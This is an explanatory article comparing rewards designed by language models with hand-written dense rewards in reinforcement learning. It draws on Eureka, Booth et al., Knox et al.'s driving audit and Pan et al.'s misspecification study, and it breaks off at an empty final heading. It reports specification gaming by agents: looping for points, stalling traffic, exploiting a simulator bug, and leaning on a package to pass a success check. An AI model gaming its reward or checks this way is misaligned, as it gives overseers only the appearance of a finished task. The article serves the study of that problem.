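# Can rewards derived from language models outperform hand-written dense rewards, and what would that show about reward misspecification?

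## What is a dense reward, and what does it mean for another reward to beat it?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It tries actions in an environment, receives a number called the reward in response, and over many attempts tends towards the behaviour that earns the most reward. Engineers mostly design rewards by hand: they write a formula, train an agent on it, and adjust the formula based on the result. In recent years researchers have given part of this job to language models, the systems behind chatbots, which can also write computer code. Several groups report that the resulting rewards train better agents than formulas written by experts. The significance of these results depends on what the researchers measured and what the experts' formulas were supposed to do.

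A common test case is Farama Foundation's *Humanoid Standup*, in which a simulated robot with a torso, two arms and two legs starts on the ground and has to get up and stay up. At every step the agent receives the state, which is 348 numbers describing the robot's joint positions, its speeds and the forces on its body. The agent responds with an action, which is a set of 17 torques, one for each hinge, each between −0.4 and 0.4. The policy is the learned rule that turns states into actions, and is now usually a neural network. Each attempt, or episode, lasts 1,000 steps of 0.05 seconds, or 50 simulated seconds.

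The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. The agent looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected return:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $T$ is the length of the episode, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes early rewards count more than late ones. Researchers often train with the discount and then report the undiscounted sum.

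The reward that ships with the standing-up robot is dense, which means that the agent gets some reward at every step:

$$r=\frac{z}{0.05}+1-0.1\,\lVert a\rVert^{2}-\text{(contact penalty)}$$

The height of the torso in metres is $z$, so a torso one metre up earns 20 points per step. The term $\lVert a\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared torques, a charge for effort, and the contact penalty grows with the external forces on the body. The weights matter as much as the choice of terms. With all 17 hinges at full torque the effort charge comes to about 0.27 points, and the robot earns that back by lifting its torso 1.4 centimetres. (The constant 1 does nothing here. Every episode runs the full 1,000 steps, so every policy collects the same 1,000 points from it.)

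A sparse reward for the same robot would give one point once it is on its feet and balanced, and nothing before. This matches what people want from the robot much more closely than a dense reward does, but it is nearly useless early in training. An untrained policy twitches on the floor and scores zero every time, so the learner has no basis for favoring one movement over another.

An episodic reward is a single number given at the end of an episode. In *Latent Reward*, Qu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) took four simulated robot tasks, including this one, added up the dense rewards over each episode and gave the agent the total at the last step. The agent receives the same total reward as before, but it can no longer see which of the 1,000 steps earned it and has to work that out, a problem called credit assignment.

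Engineers write dense rewards because the reward that matches the goal is often too hard to learn from. In the standard textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto advise that a reward should communicate "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues found that practice is different. Of the 24 practitioners they surveyed, 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. They also gave 30 people with training in the field, most of them graduate students, a small task for which a sparse reward would have been enough. All but one added intermediate rewards anyway, a practice known as reward shaping.

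### The reward design problem

Shaping makes the reward different from the goal, so it helps to have separate symbols for them. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) supplied these in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* They were thinking about animals. Natural selection depends on reproductive success, but an animal acts on hunger, thirst and curiosity, which affect reproduction only indirectly. Their framework has a learning agent $A$, a set of candidate reward functions for it, and a fitness function $F$ that gives a single score to the agent's whole history. The optimal reward is the candidate that leads the agent to the highest expected fitness, and it need not resemble $F$.

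They showed this in a 6 × 6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness goes up by one for every step on which the agent is not hungry. Drinking does not add to fitness directly, but a thirsty agent cannot eat, and thirst returns with probability 0.1 per step. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps, and many produced more fitness than any reward built directly from fitness. The best one gave the agent 1.0 or 0.5 for not being hungry. It penalized the agent 0.05 per step for being both hungry and thirsty, but only 0.01 for being hungry and not thirsty. That difference of 0.04 gave the agent a small incentive to drink. Much larger incentives worked less well because the agent stayed near the water and ate too little.

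So an agent can do better on the goal when trained on a substitute reward than when trained on the goal itself. Singh, Lewis and colleagues pointed out in a later paper, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, that this follows from the definition of the best reward. Rewarding fitness directly is one of the candidates in the search, so the best candidate can never do worse than that, and in general it will do better.

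Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, restated the problem for rewards written as computer code. (Eureka is a system in which a language model drafts reward functions and the search keeps those whose agents score best.) For an environment $M$, a learning algorithm $A$ and a task metric $F$, the designer wants the reward

$$R^{*}=\arg\max_{R}\;F\big(A_M(R)\big)$$

$R$ is a candidate reward, and $A_M(R)$ is the policy that the algorithm produces by training on $R$ in the environment $M$. $F$ is a score for that finished policy, and the designer can use it only by submitting policies to be scored. For the standing-up robot, $R$ might be the height formula above and $F$ the share of episodes in which the robot ends on its feet. The algorithm uses $R$ thousands of times during training, while $F$ is computed afterwards, without using the formula for $R$.

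The term "ground truth" blurs this distinction. Ma and colleagues use it for $F$, while Qu and colleagues use it for the benchmark reward, the dense reward that ships with the test environment. Qu and colleagues both train the rival agent on the benchmark reward and score every agent with it. Researchers can easily use one reward for both purposes because, as Roy (2024) observes in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, most research reports results on established benchmarks with pre-defined rewards, so many researchers never have to write a reward themselves.

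### A poor teaching signal and a wrong goal

The expression $F(A_M(R))$ can come out low for two quite separate reasons.

One possible fault is that $R$ encodes the wrong goal. The policy with the highest return under $R$ is then one the designer does not want, and even a perfect learning algorithm would learn it. This is called reward misspecification. The other is that $R$ is hard to learn from. Its best policy is good, but the algorithm being used does not find it in the available training time. The sparse reward for the standing-up robot is the clearest example, because it describes the goal about as well as one could ask but gives an untrained policy almost no guidance. A reward can have both faults at once.

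In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a similar split into a set of small test worlds. Each world has a performance function, hidden from the agent, that measures the behaviour the designers intended. They call a problem a specification problem when this function differs from the reward, and a robustness problem when the two agree and the difficulty lies elsewhere.

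Google DeepMind (2020) warns that shaping, or adding intermediate rewards, makes an objective easier to learn but can change which policy is optimal, unless the added rewards are "potential-based" (roughly, the agent gains reward for making progress and loses the same amount if it undoes that progress). Its example is the boat-racing game Coast Runners, in which the agent got extra reward for hitting green blocks along the track. The best policy under that reward was to go round in circles hitting the same blocks, without needing to finish the race.

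In a small enough world, a researcher can test directly whether a reward specifies the wrong goal. Booth and colleagues did this in a version of the food-and-water grid, using the rewards submitted by their 30 participants. They computed the optimal policy for each reward by value iteration, which uses the rules of the world, so the result does not depend on how well an agent learns. For 53% of the participants, the optimal policy fell short of the task in at least one layout of the grid. One participant gave rewards of 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being fed but thirsty, and −1 for being both hungry and thirsty. Under this reward, the optimal policy is to stand at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 on every step and never eating, even though the values look like a sensible ranking of how pleasant each state is.

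How well a reward trains an agent, on the other hand, depended on the learning algorithm. The same researchers took 107 of the participants' rewards, all of which encoded the right policy at least in the easier layouts, and trained four standard algorithms on each. With one of these rewards, DDQN scored 232,055 steps without hunger over all of training, while A2C scored 107. The gap was smaller in 30 further runs but persisted. How well the rewards worked had little or no correlation between most pairs of algorithms. For two of the four algorithms, the plain task metric, a sparse reward, beat every shaped alternative.

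Experts tune a dense reward with a particular algorithm and settings. If someone else uses a different algorithm to compare that reward with a substitute, the expert's reward can lose even though it encodes exactly the right goal.

### Three yardsticks

Researchers who report that one reward "outperforms" another have usually measured one of three things, and each of them catches different faults.

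**Return under the benchmark reward.** Qu and colleagues used this one. They trained one agent on the benchmark's dense reward and another on a substitute, which a small network had learned from the episodic totals with the help of code that a language model wrote. They then compared the two by average episode return, and the substitute came out level or ahead. Call the benchmark reward $R$, the substitute $S$, the policies that come out of training $\pi_R$ and $\pi_S$, and the return under the benchmark reward $G_R$. The finding is then

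$$G_R(\pi_S)\;\ge\;G_R(\pi_R)$$

Where the inequality is strict, $\pi_R$ is not the best policy by the standard of $R$. The agent that trained on $R$ could have collected more of $R$ and didn't. This shows something about the training, and $R$ cannot come out of it as a wrong goal, because $R$ is the thing that keeps the score. (There is one small leak. An agent that trains on the discounted sum can in principle do its job perfectly and still lose on the plain sum. The discount is part of the learning set-up, though, so even this would be a fault of the training.)

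Qu and colleagues attribute their result to the language model's reward capturing "implicit factors like costs and efficiency" that affect stability. That could well be why it trains the robot better, since a robot that keeps its balance stays up and keeps earning points for height. But if the benchmark reward left out something that people care about but that never affects the return, comparing returns would not reveal the omission.

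**An independent task metric.** Success rate is the usual choice. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) reports it for 12 tabletop tasks with a robot arm. The average success rate was 0.74 with hand-written dense rewards and 0.87 with rewards from Eureka. Training directly on the success signal, a sparse reward, gave only 0.17. That reward encodes the goal exactly as the metric defines it, so a low score is not enough to infer that a reward has the wrong goal.

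The gap between 0.74 and 0.87 could arise because the experts' rewards are harder to learn from, or because the policies that maximize them aren't the ones that succeed most often. Success rates alone can't distinguish these explanations, but it helps to compute the return of the policy trained on the substitute under the expert's reward. If that return is higher than the expert-trained policy's, the expert's reward ranks the two policies correctly, and the learner failed to find the better one. If it is lower even though the policy succeeds more often, the expert's reward ranks the worse policy higher, which is direct evidence that it encodes something other than success. The first outcome doesn't fully clear the expert's reward, since it might still misrank some third policy, but it means this particular win is not evidence that the reward is misspecified.

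People also write the success metric, and it can be incomplete too. Lee and colleagues therefore also report an alignment rate, which is a judgement of how well a policy's behaviour matches the written instruction. They record five videos of each trained policy and send them with the instruction to GPT-4.1, a model that can interpret video. GPT-4.1 grades each video four times on a five-point scale, and the alignment rate is the average grade, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

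In one of their tasks, a humanoid robot has to walk up to a package, stand behind it, keep contact with it and push it to a target. Early in the search, their system found a reward whose policy succeeded every time but had an alignment rate of 0.30. The robot was leaning its torso on the package. Across the four humanoid tasks, Eureka, the other automatic system, scores higher than theirs on success (0.52 to 0.42) but lower on alignment (0.47 to 0.70).

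This is the only one of the three measurements that can detect a requirement missing from both the benchmark reward and the success check, so it comes closest to measuring misspecification. It is also the least reliable, because the judge is a model that sees only a handful of clips. Lee and colleagues' own system chooses its rewards through similar video grading, with GPT-5 as the grader, so it is already selecting for something close to what this measurement scores. The humanoid benchmark also came without written instructions, so Lee and colleagues wrote them from the official task definitions. A low alignment rate for a policy trained on the benchmark's dense reward therefore means that the policy departed from instructions other people wrote after the reward. A video grade can't show whether the people who wrote that reward would have minded a robot leaning on the box.

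## What do hand-written dense rewards leave out?

One explanation for the success of language-model rewards is that hand-written rewards are incomplete. People judge a performance on many factors, but a designer writes down only a few of them. Qu and colleagues give the example of soccer players, whom people judge on avoiding injuries and coordinating with teammates as well as scoring goals.

The argument is strongest for driving. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists eight things a driving reward may need to cover: progress towards the destination, time on the road, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and effects on the world outside the car. The right balance depends on whom the designer asks, since passengers, manufacturers, regulators and pedestrians want different things.

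A designer who leaves a factor out of a dense reward in effect gives it a weight of zero, because the reward is usually a weighted sum, $r=w_1f_1+w_2f_2+\dots$. An agent that maximizes the sum will give up any amount of the missing factor for the smallest gain in another. Knox and colleagues describe a driving reward that counts progress but ignores the passengers. A car trained on it may accelerate and brake violently, because nothing in the sum discourages that.

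If this is why hand-written rewards lose, the gaps should be visible in the formulas, which anyone can look up.

### Four benchmark formulas

The standing-up robot is one of the test environments in Gymnasium, a collection that the Farama Foundation maintains. Three others are simpler. The robot in *Half Cheetah* is a two-dimensional runner with six driven joints. The robot in *Walker2D* is also two-dimensional and has six driven joints, but it walks upright on two legs. In *Reacher*, an arm with two joints must bring its fingertip close to a target that appears at a random position.

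In the table, $v$ is forward speed in metres per second, $d$ is the distance from fingertip to target in metres, $F$ is the external contact forces, and $z$ and $a$ are the torso height and the torques, as before. The third column gives the penalty per step for running every joint at full torque. The last column converts that penalty into the quantity the task mainly rewards.

| Task | Reward per step | Cost of full torque | Equivalent to |
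|---|---|---|---|
| Standing up | $z/0.05+1-0.1\lVert a\rVert^2-5\times10^{-7}\lVert F\rVert^2$ | 0.27 | 1.4 cm of torso height |
| Half Cheetah | $v-0.1\lVert a\rVert^2$ | 0.6 | 0.6 m/s of speed |
| Walker2D | $1+v-0.001\lVert a\rVert^2$ | 0.006 | 0.006 m/s of speed |
| Reacher | $-d-0.1\lVert a\rVert^2$ | 0.2 | 20 cm of distance |

(The Reacher weight is uncertain. An older Farama Foundation page subtracts the squared torque at full weight, which is ten times as much. The current page gives 0.1 and also describes the defaults as effectively unchanged, and these can't all be right.)

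All four rewards penalize effort, but they measure it crudely. The mechanical power of a joint is its torque multiplied by its rotation speed, and none of the formulas includes that speed. A joint straining against a fixed load therefore receives the full penalty while doing no mechanical work, and a fast joint under light torque receives almost no penalty.

Hand-written dense rewards mostly leave out posture. The cheetah's reward has no term for it and the episode never ends early, so a cheetah that slides along on its back scores the same as one that runs on its feet at the same speed and effort. The walker's episode does end early if the torso leaves the range between 0.8 and 2 metres or tilts by more than one radian (about 57 degrees), and the agent then loses all the reward it could still have earned. The designers put this posture requirement in the rule for ending the episode, so someone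 who reads only the reward formula will miss it. Within those limits posture doesn't affect the reward, so a walker isn't penalized for leaning at 50 degrees.

None of the four benchmark rewards has a term for smoothness. Their effort penalty depends on the size of the torque, not on how much it changes, so a joint that flips between full forward and full backward torque at every step gets the same penalty as one that holds full torque steadily. Penalizing the flipping requires a term that compares each action with the previous one. Such a term is easy to write by hand, and DexForce's *Reward Functors*, the documentation of a robot-learning framework, offers one ready-made, along with a penalty for joints that come close to their limits.

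Whether that makes them wrong depends on the goal. The documented goal for the cheetah is to run forward as fast as possible, and a cheetah on its back meets it if that is the fastest way to travel. How a robot moves matters more on real hardware, which can be damaged. In *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots*, He, Dong and colleagues (2025) taught a real humanoid to get up from its back or its front, on ground that included grass slopes and stone tile. The task is close to the benchmark's, but they present smooth motion as one of their main achievements, and the benchmark formula has no term for it.

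Even on real robots, it isn't clear which extra reward terms help. Van Marum, Shrestha and colleagues (2024) write in *Revisiting Reward Design and Evaluation for Robust Humanoid Standing and Walking* that recent humanoid walking controllers differed mainly in their reward functions, and that earlier work had no clear method for testing new ones systematically.

### A term can be present but too light

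Effort fits the omission argument less well than posture does, because the hand-written reward already includes a term for it. Suppose a robot has two possible gaits. Gait A has a speed of 5 and a squared torque of 4, and gait B has a speed of 4.8 and a squared torque of 1. B is 4% slower but reduces squared torque by three quarters, which many engineers would consider a good trade.

With the cheetah's weight of 0.1, gait A earns $5-0.1\times4=4.6$ points per step and gait B earns $4.8-0.1\times1=4.7$, so B scores higher. With the walker's weight of 0.001, A earns 4.996 and B earns 4.799, so A scores higher. The walker figures omit the constant 1 that both gaits receive. The two gaits tie where $5-4w=4.8-w$, at a weight of about 0.067.

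The Farama Foundation also publishes versions of these tasks that return speed and effort as separate numbers. *MO-Walker2D* multiplies them by 1 and 0.001 to recover the standard walker reward, while *mo halfcheetah* uses 1 and 0.1 for the cheetah. The robots have different bodies, so the weights needn't be equal, but a hundredfold difference in the effort weight is enough to reverse the ranking of A and B.

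The walker's reward formula includes an effort term, but its weight is so small that an agent trained on the formula will behave almost as if the term weren't there. The squared torques of the six joints add up to at most 6, so the effort penalty always lies between 0 and 0.006. To make up for running 0.2 slower, gait B would have to reduce squared torque by 200, but it can reduce it by at most 6.

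Users can change this weight. For people using their own robot, Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* recommends setting it to suit the robot, starting at 0 while prototyping and increasing it as needed. The difference between a missing term and one with a small weight matters when judging what a language model contributes. If a generated reward includes an energy term and the benchmark reward already had one, the model has changed its weight or how energy is measured, rather than adding a factor that the engineers forgot.

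### The audit of driving rewards

Knox and colleagues looked for similar faults in published research. They gathered 19 papers on training driving agents, including every one they could find at the top robotics and machine-learning venues, and studied ten in detail, mostly by writing to the researchers. They then calculated the total each reward function would give over hypothetical trips. This involved no training, so a poor learning algorithm can't be responsible for the results.

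Their simplest test compares a trip in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it stays parked. The comparison could be calculated for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of those nine gave the higher score to the trip that ended in a crash.

The second test asks how much risk a reward tolerates. Let $G$ be the total reward for a trip, and let $p$ be the probability of arriving safely at which driving and staying parked are worth the same:

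$$G(\text{parked})=p\,G(\text{arrive})+(1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

Knox and colleagues solved this for $p$ and converted the answer into kilometres per collision. In a made-up example, a car earns 10 points per kilometre, loses $C$ points in a crash, and earns nothing while parked. Driving breaks even at one crash every $C/10$ kilometres. A penalty of 100 points therefore makes a crash every 10 kilometres acceptable, even though it is ten times the reward for a kilometre. A designer who wants a million kilometres between crashes has to set the penalty at 10 million points.

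None of the nine rewards required safer driving than Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States. Even under the strictest reward, a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as those drivers would be acceptable. One of the nine came from a racing video game, which Knox and colleagues say should not be held to real-world standards. A checklist of factors would not catch this fault, because a reward can include collisions and still penalize them far too lightly.

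A small crash penalty can be defended on the grounds that a beginner crashes constantly. If the penalty is too large, the learner may learn never to move, because driving would earn it less reward. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but answer that the designer can start from a better policy, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. Both approaches require the designer to know the true value and keep it separate from the value that helps a beginner learn.

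Many of the driving rewards also contained terms that didn't belong. Thirteen of the 19 papers used shaping terms, for example to keep the car near the middle of its lane, to discourage lane changes or to keep the steering straight. These are rules of thumb, and they are sometimes bad advice. A penalty for changing lanes, for instance, discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. The researchers in the racing project noticed that their cars took poor lines around the track, partly because the reward had taught them to stay in the centre. So adding factors to a reward doesn't necessarily bring it closer to what people want, which is a problem for any argument that language models write better rewards because they think of more factors.

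Measures other than rewards also have gaps. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report the miles driven per disengagement, which is when the automatic system switches off or the safety driver takes over. Knox and colleagues point out that this metric, like miles per collision and miles per fatality, covers only two of their eight factors.

The audit is old and covered research prototypes, but its findings about how people write rewards are harder to dismiss as a problem specific to driving. All eight research groups that described their process to Knox and colleagues had started with a weighted sum, then adjusted the weights or terms by trial and error until the agent drove satisfactorily. Designers who work this way see spectacular failures and fix the reward, but they are much less likely to notice a collision penalty that is several thousand times too small.

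### Rewards with nothing missing

Booth and colleagues gave their 30 participants a food-and-water grid with only two factors, hunger and thirst, and every reward in the study assigned values to both. More than half of the submitted rewards still encoded the wrong task even though none left out a factor, so omission can't fully explain faulty rewards.

The participants' comments suggest a different cause. As they worked, 83% of them reasoned about how good each state was relative to the others and set the values to match. Only 30% mentioned that the agent adds rewards up over time. One participant gave 0.5 per step for being hungry but not thirsty, the same for being fed but thirsty, and 1 for being neither. This works when the food and water are in neighbouring corners. When they are in opposite corners, the best policy is to stay at the water and collect 0.5 per step forever, because the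 agent would lose too much reward walking to the food. At one point in the session, the participant had said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go".

Trial and error adds a second problem, which Booth and colleagues call overfitting. A reward is overfitted if it beats some alternative with the algorithm and settings the designer tried, but does worse than that alternative across the wider range of algorithms and settings that someone might use. To measure this, they trained agents on 5,196 rewards for the grid using Q-learning, a simple algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state. They then changed one setting at a time, either the discount factor or the learning rate (how far each new experience shifts the estimates), and ranked the rewards again. The agreement between rankings was 0.04 to 0.12, on a scale where 1 means identical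 rankings and 0 means no relation.

One of these rewards gave the agent 0.1 when it was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Booth and colleagues retrained agents on it 1,000 times. With a discount factor of 0.8, the average number of steps without hunger over training was between about 87,000 and 102,000. With the same task and reward but a discount factor of 0.99, it was between about 5,000 and 20,000.

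The participants made this mistake too. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in at least the easier layouts, 15 had earlier dropped a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. One of them dropped a reward that scored 138,092 with the DDQN algorithm and submitted one that scored 1,031. The submitted reward may have suited that participant's settings.

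Hand-tuning is still the usual way to build intermediate rewards. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes most shaping as bonuses for subgoals, which take domain knowledge and manual tuning to get right. Tuning doesn't always help. In one of the paper's small grid tasks, where the agent has to get past lava to reach a goal, agents succeeded 63.1% of the time with carefully hand-tuned bonuses and 64.4% with none. Results varied too much between training runs for this difference to be meaningful.

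### What more capable agents did with faulty rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, sorted faulty rewards into three kinds, using the example of a city that wants short commutes and low carbon emissions. In misweighting, the reward contains the right factors in the wrong proportions, such as too small a penalty for the acceleration that causes emissions. In ontological misspecification, the reward uses the wrong measure of the goal, such as average vehicle speed instead of average commute time. In scope misspecification, the reward measures the right thing over too small an area. For example, a city that monitors only its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

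They built nine faulty rewards of these kinds in four simulations: traffic, a COVID epidemic, blood glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each faulty reward and scored them on the reward it was meant to stand in for, which they call the true reward. They also varied how capable the agents were, mainly by making the neural networks between 100 and 10,000 times larger. As the agents improved, they tended to score higher on the faulty reward and lower on the true one. The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell suddenly once the network passed a certain size.

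In the traffic simulation, the trained agent controlled a car that had to merge onto a highway, and the faulty reward was average speed. Agents with small networks merged, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Agents with large networks stopped on the ramp and stayed there. This raised the average speed, because far more cars were on the highway than on the ramp, but it also raised the average commute time, because the passengers on the ramp were stuck.

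Of the nine, the COVID simulation is the closest to the omission argument. Each day the agent could tighten, loosen or keep the rules on social distancing. The true reward covered public health, the economy and political cost, and the faulty reward left out political cost. Pan and colleagues classify this as a wrong measure, though it could equally count as giving political cost a weight of zero. The larger networks tightened the rules earlier, before clear public signs of infection. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, so the policy was better on the two factors the reward included. It was worse on political cost, since restrictions without visible illness are likely to provoke unrest.

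In other cases the damage is more debatable. The glucose agent, which gave insulin to a simulated diabetic, had a reward based on health risk, while the true reward was based on the patient's expected costs. Larger networks reduced the risk further but used more insulin, and treatment became more expensive overall, with insulin priced at \$0.32 a unit and an emergency visit at \$1,350. Pan and colleagues take the view of a patient who can't afford the extra cost. A richer patient might well prefer the faulty reward. In one of the Riverraid tests, the true reward did not fall as the networks grew, although the faulty reward penalized shooting, which earns points in the game. The larger networks shot less, flew better, survived longer and collected more points. But some agents exploited a simulator bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, which earned them a high score on the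 faulty reward.

The researchers designed the faults themselves, so five out of nine is weak evidence of how often real rewards fail. But the experiments show that a faulty reward can look fine for a long time. In most cases the faulty and true rewards were positively correlated, even where training on the faulty reward lowered the true one, so someone checking ordinary behaviour would have seen little sign of a problem.

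One Riverraid reward had the same fault as the walker's effort term. The true reward was for staying alive while moving smoothly, but the faulty version gave smoothness too little weight. Larger networks did not reduce the true reward, but longer training did, after an initial period in which the true and faulty rewards rose together. A designer who stopped training during that period would have seen the agent improve and had no reason to change the weight.

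## How does a language model produce a reward?

A language model can choose the factors in a reward, write a formula for each, set their weights, or check the trained agent for faults. Some systems use it for all four jobs. In each case the system needs information about what the designer wants, which can come from the task description, the simulator's source code, the scores of trained policies, people's comments or demonstrations, or the text the model learned from. When one of these rewards outperforms an expert's, any of these sources may explain the advantage.

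### Eureka: the model writes the whole reward

Only two parts of Eureka's prompt to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, are specific to the task. The first is a short task description, which Ma and colleagues took from the benchmark's files where they could. For a simulated humanoid, it is "To make the humanoid run as fast as possible". The second is the part of the simulator's source code that computes the agent's observations. This code shows which variables are available, such as torso position and joint speeds, but does not include the expert's reward. The rest of the prompt is generic advice, for example to return each term of the reward separately along with the total.

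The search then goes through these steps:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions independently of each other. Some crash, but in every environment at least one of the first 16 ran.
2. PPO, a standard learning algorithm, trains a fresh policy on each reward that runs.
3. The task metric scores the policies, and only the reward behind the best one survives. For the humanoid, the metric is the distance gained per step.
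4. A script writes a text summary of that policy's training. It lists the value of every reward term, and of the task metric, at regular points during training.
5. GPT-4 receives the surviving code and the summary, with tips such as changing or dropping any term whose value hardly moves. It then writes 16 new versions.

For each task, Ma and colleagues run five independent searches, each with five rounds of 16 candidate rewards. They train a separate policy on each of the 400 candidates unless its code crashes. They then do five new training runs with the best candidate, which produce the score that the paper reports. They also do five runs with the expert's reward, but without a search.

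The summary matters because the task metric shows which reward did best but not why. When Ma and colleagues reduced the summary to the metric alone, the average score on one group of nine tasks fell by 28.6%.

### Two published revisions

Ma and colleagues print some of the exchanges in full. In one, a simulated five-fingered hand has to turn an object to a target orientation, and the metric counts consecutive successes. GPT-4's first reward had a single term, $e^{-20\delta}$, where $\delta$ is 0 when the orientations match and 1 when the formula rates them furthest apart. The best score during training was 9.29, and the summary showed that the term had stayed at about 0.3 for most of the run. GPT-4 kept the term and added a penalty for spinning too fast, "to reinforce stable spinning behavior":

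$$r=e^{-20\delta}-p(\omega),\qquad p(\omega)=\begin{cases}e^{-10(\omega-5)} & \text{if }\omega>5\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $\omega$ is how fast the object rotates, in radians per second. The score rose to 10.43. But the formula doesn't match GPT-4's explanation, because the penalty shrinks as the object spins faster. It is 0.37 at a speed of 5.1, 0.007 at 5.5, 0.00005 at 6 and practically zero at 20. Someone who read only the explanation would think the reward now covered stability.

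(The original term has a bug too. The simulator stores an orientation as four numbers, and flipping the sign of all four gives the same orientation, but the formula rates the flipped version as the worst possible match.)

Each score comes from one training run, so the gain of 1.14 may be luck. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained five policies on the expert's reward for the same task, and their scores had a standard deviation of 1.23.

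In another exchange, the humanoid's reward started the round as $e^{v}+e^{h}$, where $v$ is forward speed and $h$ is torso height. The summary showed the speed term climbing from 1 to about 200 while the height term stayed near 3.3. GPT-4 responded with

$$r=e^{v/5}+e^{h/10}-e^{\lVert a\rVert/5}$$

and the metric improved from 3.79 to 4.37. The last term is a charge for effort. Neither the task description nor the metric mentions effort, so the idea must have come from what GPT-4 had learned about rewards in general. The charge is also heavy. If each of the robot's 21 actions lies between −1 and 1, full effort costs 1.5 points more than none, and the robot gains that much by speeding up from a standstill to about 4.6 m/s. The charge in the hand-written walker reward never exceeds 0.006.

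GPT-4 seems to have added the effort term without being asked. The search kept it because the robot ran faster, and no step checks whether the robot also used less energy. If the term had slowed the robot down, a reward that produced a faster robot would have replaced it. GPT-4 can propose any factor, but the search keeps it only if the policies trained with it score well on the metric.

Ma and colleagues also ran a version in which a person replaced the metric and the summary. GPT-4 wrote one reward per round, and the person watched the robot trained on it and typed a comment. The robot moved like a "forward squat jump", then like a "duck walk", then hopped on one foot. Once the person had to point out that GPT-4 had dropped the low-torso penalty it had added a round earlier. In this version, the person supplied knowledge of the goal by watching the behaviour, and each comment required training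 one policy.

### The model picks the terms and data set the weights

Weights are hard to guess, so some methods don't have the language model set them. Others, such as Language to Rewards (Yu and colleagues, 2023), have people write the reward terms and the model fill in only the numbers. Ma and colleagues built a version of Language to Rewards for comparison. For the running humanoid, the model set a target height of 1.1, a target speed of 3.6 and a target heading. The speed term penalizes any difference from the target, so the robot lost reward for going faster than 3.6, although the task was to run as fast as possible. The result was no better than training on the task metric directly.

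*Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of the field, describes several methods in which the model chooses the terms and data determine the weights. In Self-Alignment, the model proposes the features and the form of the reward, and rankings of the agent's attempts then fix the numbers. Suppose a reward has the form $w_1\cdot\text{progress}-w_2\cdot\text{wobble}$. Attempt A has progress 0.9 and wobble 0.6, attempt B has 0.8 and 0.1, and the ranking prefers B. The weights must then satisfy

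$$0.8w_1-0.1w_2>0.9w_1-0.6w_2$$

which means that $w_2$ must be more than a fifth of $w_1$. Each further comparison narrows the range. ELEMENTAL uses demonstrations in place of rankings, and infers the weights that would make the demonstrated behaviour score well. The latent reward of Qu and colleagues also belongs here, with the episodic totals as its data.

These methods can use rankings to set the weights, so they don't need a new policy for every setting. What they learn about the goal depends on the source of the data. Demonstrations provide information from people, while Qu and colleagues' totals provide information from the benchmark reward. In the R\* method, a language model acts as the critic when the system adjusts the weights, so part of the guidance again comes from the model's own interpretation of the task.

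If the language model leaves a feature off the list, no data can give that feature weight. The omission is as permanent as an engineer's would be, unless the method also revises the list.

### The model as judge

A language model can also score behaviour without writing a formula. In *Reward Design with Language Models* (2023), Kwon, Xie and colleagues had a user describe the desired behaviour in words. A GPT-family model then read an account of what the agent had done and gave a yes-or-no reward. They used this for negotiation games, where a goal such as fairness is easy to describe but hard to write as a formula. The user's description is the only statement of the goal, and the method trains one policy with no search. However, it has to query the model throughout training, and the behaviour has to be described in text, which is easier for a negotiation than for control of 17 torques.

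RL-VLM-F avoids both limits. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, compares two pictures of the environment and picks the one closer to the stated goal. A small network learns a reward that agrees with these choices, and the agent trains on that reward. The large model is needed only for the comparisons. According to the review, a robot hand close to a cup may look the same in a picture as one holding it firmly, and a pose may look right even when the robot is moving far too fast to stay in it.

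More recent systems train a vision-language model specifically to produce rewards. For example, *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) starts from a four-billion-parameter model and trains it on over a million recordings, mostly of robots handling objects. Given a video and an instruction, the trained model estimates at each frame how far the task has progressed and whether it is finished. It can also compare two videos and pick the better attempt.

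For an expert demonstration of $T$ frames, the training target for progress at frame $t$ is $t/T$. A frame halfway through therefore counts as half the task, even if the robot has only lined up its gripper by then. Failed attempts have no such target, so Liang and colleagues use them only in comparisons, where a successful video of the same task should rank higher. They also create artificial failures by pairing a video with another task's instruction and setting the progress target to zero. In other cases, they play part of a demonstration backwards, so that the robot appears to undo its work and the target falls.

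This reward needs no source code, task metric or search over policies. The instruction and demonstrations specify the goal, and the demonstrations may convey things nobody wrote down, such as how gently people put a cup on a table. But the model receives only eight frames of a video at a time, so a jerk between two frames can't affect its estimate.

### Keeping more of the search history

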